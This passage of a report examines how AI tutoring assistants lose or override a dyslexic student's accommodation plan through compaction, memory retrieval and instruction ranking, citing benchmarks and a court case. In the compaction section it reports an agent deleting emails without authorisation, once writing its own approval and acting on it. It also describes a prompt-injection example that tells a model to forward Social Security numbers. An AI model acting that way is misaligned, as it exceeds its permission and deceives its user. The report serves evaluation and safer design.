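Conversation length should be less of a problem for line 5 if the grading software starts a new context for each essay. The risk arises when a teacher pastes 25 essays into one conversation. The ban on deducting marks for spelling then applies to only one of the 25 students, and it has its own exception for spelling tests. Conditional rules like this had the lowest average in StateTrack-Bench, at 83.5 percent, though that figure is based on few test answers. By the twentieth essay, the context also contains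 many examples of the assistant correctly deducting marks from other students for spelling.

Even when grading a single essay, the assistant has to follow the rubric as well as line 5. If the rubric has a dozen criteria, the task resembles those in which Claude Opus 4.6 had 10 to 14 instructions and followed them all 56 percent of the time. Most of those failures would be on something other than spelling. A teacher can avoid the problem of the other 24 students by grading one essay per conversation and including line 5 only for Maya's, but the long rubric would still be a problem.

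Failures to follow line 6 are harder to notice. A teacher might give the assistant Maya's plan on Monday and, in the same conversation on Thursday, ask for a rota of students to read the next chapter aloud, without mentioning Maya or her plan. The assistant could name her accommodation correctly if asked and still assign her page 12, much as GPT-5.4 recommended the $349 headphones. It would help if the application repeated line 6 whenever the teacher asked for a whole-class activity, but it would have to recognise that a reading rota is one.

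Even if it wrote only one rota a week, an assistant that got line 6 right 98 percent of the time would have about a 52 percent chance of assigning Maya to read aloud at least once over a 36-week school year.

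## How a plan gets lost in summaries, memory and retrieval

In nearly all of those tests, the constraint was still in the text the model received. Real products often remove it. Software replaces a long conversation with a summary, a memory system carries only a few notes from one session to the next, and a plan in a database reaches the model only if something retrieves it. If line 2 is lost at any of these points, even a model that follows instructions perfectly may give Maya all the steps at once.

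### What happens in compaction

Compaction replaces a long conversation with a shorter version so that the assistant can continue. Tirmazi, Bishop and colleagues (2026), in *Context Compaction Theory*, describe the process in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. They found much the same design in other popular agents, which are programs that call a model repeatedly and carry out the actions it requests. It has four steps:

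1. The application counts the tokens in the conversation and acts when they pass a threshold, for example 95 percent of the model's limit.
2. It sends the conversation to a model and asks for a summary.
3. The summary takes the conversation's place. The application may keep the full transcript in storage, but the model no longer receives it.
4. Work continues until the next compaction, which summarises the old summary along with everything since.

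Rereading the full transcript for every question would be slow and expensive. Tirmazi and colleagues estimate that summarising an 800,000-token history with Claude Fable 5 would cost $13 and take at least 26 minutes.

Compaction normally leaves the system prompt intact, because the application sends it again with every request, so a plan that a school platform puts there should survive. But a plan that a teacher pasted into the chat, or that the model fetched with a tool, is part of the conversation and can disappear.

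What survives a summary depends partly on the summariser's instructions. *Lost in Context Compaction* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared two common prompts. Anthropic's default calls for anything that would help the work continue, such as its current state and the next steps, but does not mention constraints. The Pi prompt, used by the open-source agent OpenClaw, has a separate heading for the user's constraints and preferences.

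Summarisers often leave out constraints even when instructed to keep them. Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, suggest that a model writing a summary keeps what it needs to continue the task, and it can continue without the rules, though not correctly. The summariser also has to choose what to keep before the user asks the next question. After Maya has worked on fractions for 40 minutes, a useful summary would record that she is on problem 7 and keeps forgetting the common denominator. Her word bank would look irrelevant until she asked for a vocabulary quiz.

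A summary has limited space, but enough for Maya's eight lines, so space is not the main obstacle. In Wang and colleagues' tests, summaries of 100,000-token conversations averaged between about 350 and 860 tokens. Maya's lines, at roughly 100 tokens, would take up between an eighth and a third of the summary.

### The inbox experiment

Wang and colleagues began with an incident from February 2026, in which an OpenClaw agent reportedly started deleting its owner's emails after compaction. To reproduce it, they gave an agent an inbox of 460 messages and asked it to suggest deletions, adding "don't act until I tell you to." The agent ran on gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight OpenAI model. The inbox was too long to finish before compaction at 100,000 tokens. A scripted user then sent a message such as "Keep going", which did not authorise any deletion.

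| Stage | Sessions with an unauthorised deletion |
|---|---|
| Before compaction | 0 of 100 |
| After compaction | 30 of 100 |
| After compaction, with the rule restated once | 13 of 100 |

Losing the rule explains most of the deletions. The summary kept the rule in only 25 of the 100 sessions. The agent deleted emails in 2 of those 25 (8 percent) and in 28 of the other 75 (37 percent). The sessions are not fully independent, because they came from 20 original runs, each continued with five different messages.

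Restating the rule in the first message after compaction did not fully restore compliance. In one failure, the agent wrote its own approval and acted on it. In another, it asked for confirmation while already deleting.

### How much survives

The researchers then planted 15 different constraints, such as "Reply in bullet points only, no paragraphs", in long conversations of three kinds and checked whether the summaries kept them. They tested eight compactors, counting each pairing of a model and a prompt separately:

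| Compactor | Tool-use sessions | Research sessions | Chats |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep only the last five turns | 0.4% | 0% | 0% |
| LLMLingua-2, which deletes less useful words | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Gemma-4-E4B, Anthropic prompt | 12.5% | 3.6% | 2.0% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B, Anthropic prompt | 2.1% | 1.1% | 3.3% |
| gpt-oss-120b, Anthropic prompt | 18.5% | 8.4% | 1.3% |
| gpt-oss-120b, Pi prompt | 36.3% | 19.6% | 0% |
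| GPT-5.4-mini, Anthropic prompt | 53.7% | 26.0% | 28.3% |
| GPT-5.4-mini, Pi prompt | 88.4% | 98.0% | 6.7% |

The overall average of 17 percent doesn't describe any of these compactors well. The first six rows average about 6 percent and the two for GPT-5.4-mini average about 50 percent, even though GPT-5.4-mini had conversations more than twice as long. The chats were an especially hard case, because the researchers made each one by joining about 128 shorter conversations. A single lesson would be more coherent, but a thread that a teacher has used since September might not be.

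Constraints were more likely to be retained when the conversation was shorter or when they appeared later in it. On the tool-use sessions, retention reached about 90 percent when the conversation was 10,000 tokens long. At 100,000 tokens, gpt-oss-120b with the Pi prompt kept 36 percent of constraints from the first message, 57 percent from the middle and 80 percent from the end. Halving the conversation to 50,000 tokens raised retention from the first message to 59 percent but barely changed retention from the end. Wang and colleagues think later text is retained better because it is closer to the request for a summary, which comes at the end. A teacher who pastes in Maya's plan before anything else puts it where constraints were lost most often.

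Users can make constraints slightly more likely to be retained. Labelling a constraint as important raised retention from 9 to 22 percent with gpt-oss-120b and the Anthropic prompt. Repeating it also helped, but the gains levelled off by about 30 repetitions. An explicit instruction to preserve every standing constraint did more, raising Qwen3's retention in the chats from 3.3 to 37.6 percent. At that rate, most of Maya's plan would still be lost.

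### A separate list of constraints

Keeping a separate list of constraints worked better than relying on the summary. Wang and colleagues had a small model, Qwen3.5-9B, read each user message as it arrived and copy any lasting constraint onto the list. The application attached the list to the summary after compaction. This constraint extractor kept 90 percent of constraints in the chats, 94 percent in the tool-use sessions and 95 percent in the research sessions. Compliance rose from about 54 percent, which is close to guessing on a test with only two answers, to between 93 and 96 percent.

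The extractor would need changes before it could protect an IEP. It takes constraints only from what the user types, so it would miss a plan that the model had fetched from the school's records. It would also treat Maya as an authority on her own plan. If she typed "from now on just give me all the steps", the extractor would probably add that to the list, since it is a clear instruction about future answers. A school already has the approved constraint records and can attach those instead of guessing at accommodations from conversation.

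### Stronger models and real sessions

Salle and colleagues tested stronger models on longer tasks. Their agents rebuilt existing programs from scratch under three rules against cheating: no copying the original, no internet access and no deriving the new program from the old one. The rules appeared once, in the first message. The summariser had specific instructions to include constraints that should persist.

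The first summary still left out an average of 0.92 of the three rules, or about a third. By the tenth summary the average was 1.93, and by the thirtieth 2.65. A rule that one summary omits has little chance of returning, because the next summary builds on that one. Part of the rise may come from the mix of models, though. GPT-5.3-Codex compacted far more often than Claude Opus 4.6, so it contributed more of the late summaries, and it also lost the most rules:

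| Model | Rules missing per summary, out of 3 | Summaries missing all 3 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 2.73 | 80% |
| GPT-5.4 | 1.76 | 25% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.51 | 0% |

Compacting the conversation earlier or later made little difference to how well Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 did the work itself. The agents could reread their own files to see what they had built, but the rules existed only in the conversation. Similarly, a school that judged a tutor only by the quality of its explanations would not notice that line 2 had been lost. The study cannot show whether losing the rules led to more cheating, because the cheating began before the first compaction.

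Salle and colleagues also examined 44 real coding sessions in which people had given a total of 269 constraints before a compaction. The summaries kept 81 percent of them, or about 75 percent according to a second model judge. They lost 6 percent of specifications of what to build, but 36 percent of instructions on how to work and 37 percent of instructions on what to leave alone.

Most of Maya's plan falls into the groups that fared badly. "One step at a time" and the break every 20 minutes are about how to work, and the lines on spelling marks and reading aloud are about what not to do. The word bank is more like a specification, and an assistant halfway through writing a vocabulary test could see it on the page.

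The gap between 17 and 81 percent has at least two likely causes. Wang and colleagues used mostly smaller models, and they planted constraints in conversations about other things, whereas the coders' constraints concerned the task at hand. An accommodation is closer to the planted constraints, since it comes from a document written months before the lesson and is unrelated to the subject being taught.

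Many of Maya's own sessions would never trigger compaction, because an hour of short exchanges is far below a threshold of 100,000 tokens. Compaction is more likely in a teacher's long planning thread, or in any product that compacts early to save money or because models reason less well over long contexts.

### When her question never mentions her disability

Memory between sessions usually works by searching saved notes. When a new question arrives, software finds the notes that most resemble it and adds them to the context. Most systems measure resemblance with embeddings, which are lists of numbers that are similar for texts on similar subjects.

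Two 2025 tests, PersonaMem and PrefEval, measured whether assistants recall a user's current profile and follow stated preferences over a long context, according to the survey *Always-On Agents* (2026). *Keep It InMind* (Li, Du and colleagues, 2026) distinguished recalling a fact from applying it. In one of its 125 tasks, a user mentions a tree-nut allergy and asks for a macaron recipe 38 sessions later. Macarons contain almond flour, but nothing in the question resembles the note about the allergy.

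Six memory systems, all using GPT-5-mini to write the answers, could usually state such a fact when asked directly, and one always could. On indirect questions, they gave a suitable answer at most 14.4 percent of the time, while a simple search over the old conversations reached 16 percent. When the researchers put the fact directly in the context, the same model succeeded in 84 percent of cases. Retrieval had usually failed to find the fact, which reached the model for no more than 12 percent of the indirect questions.

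Li and colleagues deliberately made these tasks hard by discarding 700 of their 1,000 drafts, in which an ordinary search would have found an obvious match. The 16 percent therefore doesn't measure how memory systems perform in general. But line 2 creates the same mismatch between question and stored text all the time. When Maya types "how do I find the area of this triangle?", a search for similar text will return last week's geometry, not "Directions one step at a time".

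Letting the model run its own searches may not help either. One of the six systems could run up to 15 rounds of searching and still applied the fact less than 8 percent of the time, because each query started from the same question. Similarly, an AI tutor with access to the student database would have to check it before answering a question about triangles, even though nothing in the question prompts it to.

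The simplest remedy in the study worked best. The software kept a profile of up to 200 lines, updated it after every session and put all of it in the system prompt, which raised the success rate to 68.8 percent. Li and colleagues don't recommend this for general use because it exposes a person's whole profile in every conversation, but a list of eight accommodations without a name or diagnosis reveals much less.

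### When last year's plan comes back

Suppose Maya's grade 6 plan gave her time and a quarter on quizzes, and her team raised it to time and a half this year. On a 20-minute quiz, the old plan would give her five minutes less than the new one.

Memory systems that add new notes without removing old ones make this error more likely. Earlier tests barely measured it. *From Recall to Forgetting* (2026) notes that LongMemEval, a widely used memory test, spreads its updates over at most two sessions, and PersonaMem over at most three. *When Does Memory Help?* (2026) found that when a search returned old and new values together without dates, agents sometimes asked which was right, sometimes chose the old one and sometimes averaged them. Averaging would give Maya 27.5 minutes, which matches neither plan.

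More search results can make the problem worse. *When Retrieval Is Not Enough* (Poikarayil, Babu and colleagues, 2026) tested Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small older model, on questions about facts that had changed. Its accuracy fell from 45 to 32 percent when the search returned up to 512 tokens of evidence instead of 64, even though the evidence always included the newest statement. Most errors were on questions where the search had also returned an obsolete version.

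*STALE* (Chao, Bai and colleagues, 2026) tested models on changes that users only implied, such as when a user mentions a broken leg months after describing a daily bicycle commute. The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, handled 55.2 percent of 1,200 questions correctly, and GPT-5.4 handled 15.7 percent. When a single fact had changed, such as where someone lives, Gemini identified the outdated fact 92 percent of the time if asked about it directly, but flagged it only 30 percent of the time if the question assumed it was still true. A teacher who asks for "a 25-minute version of the quiz for Maya" makes a similar assumption, that 25 minutes is the right length for her.

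A revised IEP is an easier case than a broken leg because it has a date and explicitly replaces the previous plan, but the software still has to use that information. In one memory system that Chao and colleagues examined, saving new evidence brought up the matching old note 60.5 percent of the time, but the system marked only 3.3 percent of those old notes for an update. Their prototype, which labels each note as active or stale when new information arrives, raised the overall score from 8.7 to 68 percent with GPT-4o-mini. It scored only 32 to 43 percent on everyday requests that didn't mention the changed fact.

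### When a classmate's accommodations reach her

Suppose next that Maya's classmate Owen has an IEP modification that gives him ten vocabulary words instead of twenty. If the assistant applies it to Maya, she learns half the words, and Owen's private information has reached her session.

Shared devices, accounts and memory can expose one person's information to others. *When Single-User-Oriented LLM-based Assistants Involve Others* (2026), a review of earlier research, reports that shared voice assistants could reveal what one person had told them to the next person who asked. In *PiSAs* (2026), a test of agents that serve several users, adding a partly shared memory made the agents' work more complete but raised the rate at which information became visible to the wrong people from 15–28 percent to 36–50 percent.

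Whether an assistant acts on another person's record depends heavily on how the record is worded. In *Whose Credential Is It?*, Liu and colleagues (2026) stored the logins of 99 simulated users in one memory. A search for one user's login returned somebody else's for 84.7 percent of the apps that a task needed, but the agents rarely used it. They then built a worst case in which the user's own login was missing and the memory presented another person's login as the user's. All seven models, including GPT-6 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5, used the wrong account in 80 to 94 percent of runs.

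Restoring the user's own login beside the wrong one almost eliminated misuse of the wrong one in the two models that So and colleagues tested this way. Naming the owner in each note cut misuse from 92 to 1 of 305 paired runs, but much of it returned when a note named the wrong owner. Only a separate store for each user stopped other people's logins from turning up at all.

Accommodations are probably easier to mix up than logins, because a login includes a username that may reveal the mistake, while "ten vocabulary words instead of twenty" could belong to any student. If the platform removes students' names for privacy before sending accommodations to the model, the model can't detect that it has another student's accommodations, so the software has to match each record to the right student first.

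### Inserting the approved record every time

These failures point to the same design. The approved constraint records stay in the school's system, outside the conversation, and each time Maya sends a message the software does the following:

1. It identifies her from her login, not from anything in the chat.
2. It fetches her records by student code. An exact match doesn't depend on her question resembling her plan, and it can't return Owen's records unless the login or the code is wrong.
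3. It keeps only the version now in force.
4. It places those lines next to her latest message.
5. It leaves the inserted lines out of whatever the summariser and the memory system later process, so that old copies don't build up.

The records should also stay separate from anything the assistant learns about Maya in conversation. *MemGuard* (2026) describes memory systems that store passing events as lasting facts and let anecdotes override explicit constraints. If Maya turned down the audio one afternoon because she had a headache, such a system might note that she prefers to read without it, and that note shouldn't be able to change line 3.

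No study has tried this design with accommodations, but Wang and colleagues tested its central step. When gpt-oss-120b could answer freely and use tools, it followed constraints 32 percent of the time after ordinary compaction and 99.7 percent of the time when the constraint came straight after the summary. That result may not hold everywhere, given the inbox agent's 13 failures. However, that agent received its reminder once and then carried on working, whereas this design would repeat the line with every message.

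In step 4, sending all eight lines with every message means that none can go missing, but a longer list makes each line harder to follow. Sending only the relevant lines brings back part of the retrieval problem, because the system has to recognise that "quiz me on these words" means a vocabulary test. A reasonable compromise is to send line 2 with every tutoring message and have the quiz software request lines 1 and 4 when it opens a quiz.

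If the records system is down, the tutor should tell Maya and her teacher that it could not load her plan. If the model received an empty list instead, it could not distinguish Maya from a student who has no accommodations.

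## When the plan conflicts with what a teacher or student asks for

Placing the lines from Maya's plan next to her latest message ensures that the model receives them, but she may be asking for something they rule out. Developers train models to rank instructions by source, so how much weight a model gives a plan depends on how the plan reached it, not on the plan's legal force.

### How models rank instructions

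OpenAI (2025) set out its ranking in the October 2025 edition of the Model Spec, the document that describes how the company wants its models to behave. From highest authority to lowest, the levels are:

1. Root: rules in the Spec that nobody can override.
2. System: further rules that OpenAI sets, some through messages it adds to a conversation.
3. Developer: instructions from the operator, which the Spec calls the developer.
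4. User: what the person using the assistant types.
5. Guideline: defaults that the context can override.
6. No authority: quoted text, images, the results of tools and the model's own earlier messages.

Under OpenAI's Model Spec, the model should follow users' requests "unless they conflict with developer-, system-, or root-level instructions". If two instructions at the same level conflict, it should follow the later one. OpenAI has revised the Spec since then, including on October 29, 2026. The blogger Mowshowitz (2026) reviewed that revision in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* and concluded that the ranking "remains fundamentally unchanged". OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* summarises the principle as putting "the letter and spirit of higher-authority instructions" first.

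One of the Spec's examples closely resembles line 2. An operator sets up an algebra tutor for a ninth grader and tells it to give hints one step at a time. The student tells the tutor to ignore its instructions and solve the whole problem. In the approved answer, the tutor keeps to the first step and asks the student how to begin.

If the school supplied Maya's plan in some other way, the same rules could produce the opposite result:

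| How line 2 reaches the model | Level | If Maya then asks for all the steps at once |
|---|---|---|
| The school's platform puts it in the system prompt | Developer | The line wins |
| Someone pastes it into the chat as plain text | User | Her request wins, because it came later |
| Someone pastes it as a quotation or uploads a photo of it | None by default | Her request wins |
| The model fetches it from the records system | None by default | Her request wins |

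Documents rank last for security reasons. In another of the Spec's examples, a user pastes in an article about productivity that ends with an instruction to search the user's email for Social Security numbers and forward them to an attacker. A model that obeyed every document would follow that instruction. Like the article, a genuine IEP is text from elsewhere that contains instructions.

A higher-ranking instruction can give a document authority. If a teacher writes "make a worksheet that follows this plan", the model should follow the plan, but the plan has only the authority of a user's request. A platform can make the plan outrank Maya's message by adding a sentence to its system prompt, such as "Follow the accommodations that the records tool returns, even if a user asks you not to."

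A plan stored only in the assistant's memory is likely to give way when a teacher or student asks for something that conflicts with it. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports that the 2026 edition adds a subsection on how memories and earlier conversations should inform the model's understanding of what people want. As Mowshowitz reads the new guidance, the model should adapt to such context without letting it override the details of a request. On that reading, an assistant that remembers Maya prefers one step at a time would still give her all the steps when she asks for them.

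The school owes the legal duty, so it has to put the plan where it outranks a student's request. It can't put the plan at root level, because only OpenAI can write root rules. Those rules include avoiding violations of law, but the October 2025 edition also bars the model from making itself an enforcer of the law.

Even then, the ranking describes intended behaviour. OpenAI acknowledged in 2025 that its production models did not yet fully reflect the Spec. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution*, which the company uses to train its Claude models, contains a similar warning about Claude's behaviour.

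### Whether models keep to the ranking

Researchers test this by giving a model a system prompt and a user request that conflict. Two tests from 2025, SysBench and IHEval, are common starting points. According to Xu and colleagues, SysBench checks whether models keep following a system prompt as a conversation continues, and IHEval checks whether they follow it when a user contradicts it. IHEval also covers tool results, but *IH-Benchmark* (2026) points out that it supplies the tool calls and their results in advance. IHEval therefore can't show whether a model would look up Maya's plan.

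Models differ in which instruction they follow when the system prompt and the user conflict. *How Language Models Choose Sides* (2026) reports tests of eight models on a benchmark of 41 conflicts. Some models tended to follow the system prompt, some tended to follow the user, and for a third group the source of the instruction made no difference. Within the Gemma 4 family, larger models gave the system prompt more weight.

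Llama-3.1-8B, a small model from 2024, usually followed the user when the user's request conflicted with the system prompt. The researchers could predict from the model's internal activity which one it would follow. By altering that activity, they raised its compliance with the system prompt from 13 to 53 percent on four of the conflicts. A school can't do this to a product it buys, but the result suggests that a model's developer could change how often the model follows the system prompt over the user.

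All 41 conflicts were about format, wording or style, because a program can check those. They are therefore a fair guide to line 2 but a poor guide to whether an assistant would reveal a student's disability.

In *Hierarchical Alignment* (2026), the strength of the wording also affected how easily a user could divert a model from its assigned task. The paper, which introduces a method for making models respect the ranking, tests weakly and strongly worded system prompts against weakly and strongly worded requests. It also counts refusals and hybrid answers separately, which a school would do well to copy. A hybrid answer might give Maya the first step and then summarise the rest, which would look like a compromise but would break line 2.

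A school could also use a method from *Where Instruction Hierarchy Breaks* (2026). In one experiment, a user asks a model that is supposed to answer in English to rewrite its last response in French. A separate prompt has the model judge whether the user's message conflicts with a higher-ranking instruction. Testing an AI tutor both ways with the request "give me all the steps" would show whether it missed the conflict with the student's plan or recognized it and complied anyway.

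Using a second model to score these tests is risky. *IF-RewardBench* (2026) reports that judge models often rated answers higher when they followed the user and violated the system prompt. On short examples built from IHEval, most judges did significantly worse than random guessing. A judge with this bias would score a tutor higher for giving Maya everything at once.

These studies provide little evidence about the assistants that schools might buy now. The named models, including Llama 3.1, Gemma 4 and Gemini 3 Flash, are older or smaller than the leading models of late 2026, which may follow the ranking more often.

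### Four requests that conflict with Maya's plan

Even a model that ranked instructions perfectly would need to know what the plan requires in each situation. The last column of this table is a judgement about good design, because no court appears to have ruled on how an assistant should handle such requests.

| Request | What the law settles | Who may decide otherwise | What the assistant should do |
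|---|---|---|---|
| A teacher wants a 20-minute quiz for everyone | Maya gets 30 minutes | Her IEP team, or her parents and the district in writing | Comply, but set her limit at 30 |
| Maya says she doesn't want the word bank | The school must still provide it | Her IEP team, or her parents and the district in writing | Keep it available and let her ignore it |
| Maya wants a calculator on a test of calculation | Her plan doesn't entitle her to one | The teacher decides what a class test measures, and the team can change the exception | Refuse, or ask the teacher if the test has no label |
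| A teacher wants an answer on the class screen that would reveal Maya's disability | The school generally needs consent to disclose it to classmates | Her parents | Comply, but leave that information out |

A teacher who asks for a 20-minute quiz probably means the usual class limit. The assistant can write the quiz, have the quiz software give Maya 30 minutes and tell the teacher privately beforehand, because a quiz that starts 25 minutes before the bell would leave her five minutes short. Her plan gives her extra time, and removing a third of her questions would not replace it. If the teacher insists on 20 minutes for Maya too, the assistant should decline to set that limit and refer the teacher to Maya's case manager.

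A one-minute drill on multiplication facts is a harder case because it measures speed. Extra time would change what the score means, but line 1 has no exception for tests of speed. The assistant should apply the line as written and suggest that the teacher raise the question with the team.

The assistant needs more tact with the word bank. The school has to provide it, but line 4 doesn't require Maya to look at it. If she dislikes it because the student beside her can see it, the software could hide it behind a button. The test would arguably still include a word bank, but the case manager should approve the change. The assistant can also tell Maya that her team could remove the line, and offer to pass on her request. Refusing to discuss it would be a mistake, because a student who keeps rejecting an accommodation may have a good reason that the team would want to know.

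On the calculation test, Maya still gets her extra time and the other accommodations that apply. The teacher can let her use a calculator for a separate section of word problems if that section measures reasoning. Removing the calculator button isn't enough if the assistant stays open, because it will work out 17 × 23 if she asks. The school has to block that help too, or close the chat during the test.

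Whether an assistant may show a student's accommodations depends on who can see the screen. The entry "Maya: 30 minutes, IEP" is fine on the teacher's laptop, because the teacher needs it to carry out the plan. FERPA, the federal student privacy law, generally bars the school from showing classmates that information from her records without a parent's consent. Removing her name may not be enough, because FERPA's rules still treat information as identifying if a reasonable person in the school community could work out with reasonable certainty whom it describes. "One student has 30 minutes" may identify Maya if she is the only one still writing.

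The assistant should put the class limit on the shared screen and send Maya's limit to the teacher separately. It shouldn't announce that it is withholding Maya's accommodations, because that would reveal that she has some. The model can't detect that a projector is on unless the application supplies that information, so the safest default is to keep individual accommodations out of any answer written for a whole class. Maya can still tell her friends about her plan.

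### Accommodations in the wrong place

The calculator case shows why a school should count it as an error when an assistant applies an accommodation where it doesn't belong. Suppose the school tests an assistant on 40 vocabulary quizzes. Thirty should have a word bank, and the other 10 should not because they measure recall. An assistant that always adds a word bank gets the first 30 right and the other 10 wrong, for an overall score of 75 percent. If the test included only the first 30, the assistant would get a perfect score. The school should therefore include both kinds of quiz and report an error rate for each, since the overall score doesn't show which kind of error the assistant makes.

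Firm wording in the system prompt could make this error more common. The instruction "Always follow the student's plan, whatever anyone says" may help a model resist Maya's request for all the steps, but it may also lead the model to ignore the exception in line 8. No one appears to have published a measurement of how often assistants over-apply accommodations, so a school would have to test both effects itself.

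### The student who graduated without learning to read

Even an accommodation that the plan allows can replace the teaching a student needs. In the Sixth Circuit's *William A. v. Clarksville-Montgomery County School System* (2025), a student graduated from a Tennessee high school with a 3.4 grade-point average but could not read or even spell his own name.

William joined the school system in fifth grade, in 2016. His IEP gave him six hours a week of one-on-one instruction in reading, writing and mathematics, and accommodations such as extra time on tests. Throughout middle school he tested below the tenth percentile in reading fluency and met none of his fluency goals. In high school, a special education teacher emailed administrators, "This kid can't read." The school later added software that read text aloud and helped him write, but his reading instruction still focused on fluency and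 left out more basic skills, such as connecting letters with sounds.

When a student was in eleventh grade, a school psychologist concluded that he had dyslexia. His parents hired a specialist, who worked with him on basic skills, and he began to make progress. The school rejected the specialist's recommendation to include the programme in his IEP.

For written assignments, William dictated his topic using speech-to-text software and pasted the text into an AI program such as ChatGPT. The program wrote a paper, and he ran it through Grammarly, a writing aid, to fix the style. The court noted that his IEP did not list all of these workarounds. The IEP did give him 24 extra hours for every assignment, which let him work at home with whatever tools he could find.

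An administrative law judge found that William could learn to read with the right instruction and ordered 888 hours of tutoring, equivalent to almost five hours a day for a 180-day school year. A federal district court ordered the same remedy, and the Sixth Circuit affirmed it in February 2025. The court rejected the school's argument that his grades and steady promotion showed that he had received an appropriate education. It said that IDEA does not guarantee that a student will learn to read, but that if a student can learn, the IEP must aim to overcome the student's particular obstacles.

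The court said that William's accommodations in mathematics had helped him learn the regular curriculum, but that his workarounds in reading "simply did the work for him."

The school violated IDEA because William's IEPs did not teach him the basic skills he needed. The AI tools helped hide the result. *Teaching and Shielding*, a note from the law firm Butler Snow, overstates AI's role when it says the violation was using AI supports in place of structured reading instruction. The opinion does not say that the school chose ChatGPT as a support, and it does not prohibit AI tools.

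The parents won because the IEP itself was inadequate, not because the school failed to implement it, so a school could lose a similar case even if its assistant delivered every accommodation perfectly. William's fluency scores had shown the problem for years. High grades would be poor evidence in a school's favour if the assistant had done the work behind them.

Educators disagree about where access ends and substitution begins. In *Accommodations vs. Teaching*, a podcast episode about the case, Troutman thought dictation would have been a perfectly good accommodation but that ChatGPT was doing William's thinking for him. A colleague suggested that a student could instead have a goal of learning to use a chatbot to develop ideas. Troutman agreed that this could work if the teacher and student had training and support. Troutman also blamed the assignment, arguing that a recorded answer could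 have met the writing standard.

For Maya, the right answer depends on what the task is meant to teach. In history, audio lets her learn about parliament without being held back by her dyslexia. Withholding it to make her practise reading would breach line 3 and could also keep her from learning the history. *William A.* does not support withholding it, because the court ordered more teaching rather than fewer accommodations. Her plan doesn't require the assistant to write her history essay, so the assistant can refuse without breaching it.

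In lessons with her reading specialist, the same audio could replace the practice Maya needs, because her fluency goal requires her to read aloud herself. But line 3 contains no exception for reading lessons, so the assistant shouldn't invent one. It can alert the specialist, who can ask the team to add an exception. In the meantime, it could invite Maya to try each sentence first while keeping the audio button in view.

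## How AI tutors perform with students who have learning difficulties

William pasted dictated text into ChatGPT and got back a finished paper. An AI tutor can also take over a student's work gradually, by supplying one step after another that she could have found herself. Several studies from 2025 and 2026 tested whether AI tutors do this and how well they respond to struggling students. None of the studies gave the tutor a legal plan to follow, so they mostly show the default behavior that a plan like Maya's would have to change.

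### When to help and when to hold back

In *When Help is Unhelpful*, Zhang, Ross and colleagues built a test called TutorMoments from 462 transcripts of real one-to-one tutoring, nearly all in mathematics, with American students in grades 2 to 7. Experienced teachers marked the moments when the tutor had to choose between making a problem more accessible (scaffolding) and asking the student for harder thinking. The test stops the transcript at such a moment and has a model take over as tutor for three messages, while another model plays the student.

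A scoring model then checks whether the tutor did what most of the teachers thought it should do at that point. It also checks for over-scaffolding, which means doing more of the thinking for the student than the student needs.

Seven models went through 520 of these moments twice. A plain prompt told them to use everything they knew about great tutoring. A detailed prompt explained the trade-off and told them to support a student who found the content hard and to challenge one who had mastered the basics. The table gives four of the models, with the plain prompt's result before the arrow:

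| Tutor | Supported the student when she needed it | Challenged her when she was ready | Avoided helping too much |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 62% → 86% | 21% → 83% | 46% → 90% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 73% → 90% | 22% → 71% | 55% → 85% |
| GPT-5.5 | 27% → 77% | 5% → 53% | 17% → 67% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 18% → 74% | 2% → 40% | 19% → 60% |
| Human tutors | 46% | 18% | 50% |

The last row makes human tutors look worse than they are. *TutorMoments* (2026), the announcement from Ai2, the nonprofit institute that released the test, explains that the teachers were looking for moments where the tutoring could have gone better.

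The improvement is encouraging for schools because they can write detailed prompts, but this prompt described what the scoring model rewarded. The scoring model also missed nearly half of the challenges teachers had noticed in the human transcripts, so the figures in the middle column are approximate.

A better score didn't always mean a more adaptable tutor, either. Zhang and colleagues compared the mix of moves each model used in the two kinds of moment. Under the detailed prompt, the difference between Claude Sonnet 4.6's two mixes more than doubled by their measure. For Claude Opus 4.8, the difference stayed about the same, even though its scores rose steeply. A model can score well by asking for an explanation every time, because the scoring doesn't penalise a challenge that comes with support. That habit would be a serious fault with line 8 of Maya's plan, which has to apply to some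 tasks and not to others.

Line 2 of Maya's plan limits how many directions she gets at once but does not call for easier mathematics, so a good tutor could follow it and still challenge her. For example, "Subtract 3 from both sides" and "What could you do first?" both give her a single action, but only the second leaves the thinking to her. TutorMoments classes breaking a problem into steps as scaffolding, so a tutor that was only following line 2 might look as if it were helping too much.

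### What a struggling student needed

*TutorCaseBench* (2026) comes closer to students like Maya, because its material comes from published case studies in education, psychology and special education. The researchers built it in four steps:

1. They searched ERIC, a US government database of education research, for studies of students with learning, emotional or behavioural difficulties, and kept 300 of 4,755 papers.
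2. Google's Gemini models extracted what each student did, what set it off, what the teacher tried and whether it worked.
3. The models turned this into 923 short dialogues, each ending with the student refusing, withdrawing or running into some other difficulty.
4. They turned the approaches that had worked into a rubric, usually of two or three criteria, which the tested tutor never sees.

The tutor gets the dialogue and one sentence about the task and setting. It writes either its next message or a plan for the coming weeks, and Gemini 3.1 Pro judges the result. Meeting any one criterion counts as success, because the criteria describe alternative ways of helping the same student.

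In one case, a boy with language-comprehension difficulties reads "5 times more" as addition and writes 10. The case study's approach was to use simpler terms such as "double" or "triple". All 11 models instead worked on the arithmetic by correcting him, explaining multiplication or asking why he had added the numbers. But they had to infer his language difficulty from a few lines of conversation, which they would not have had to do with a plan that called for simpler wording.

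Claude Opus 4.7 did best, succeeding in 55.8 percent of the written cases. In a multiple-choice version, where the tutor picks the most suitable of four strategies, it scored 63 percent. The paper concludes that models recognise a good strategy more easily than they produce one. Splitting the results by type of response makes that conclusion look too broad:

| Model | Next message: written | Next message: chosen | Long-term plan: written | Long-term plan: chosen |
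|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 67.0% | 63.2% | 43.3% | 62.7% |
| GPT-5.5 | 67.2% | 62.7% | 40.6% | 62.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 67.5% | 61.6% | 35.2% | 63.8% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 43.0% | 51.9% | 19.0% | 51.4% |

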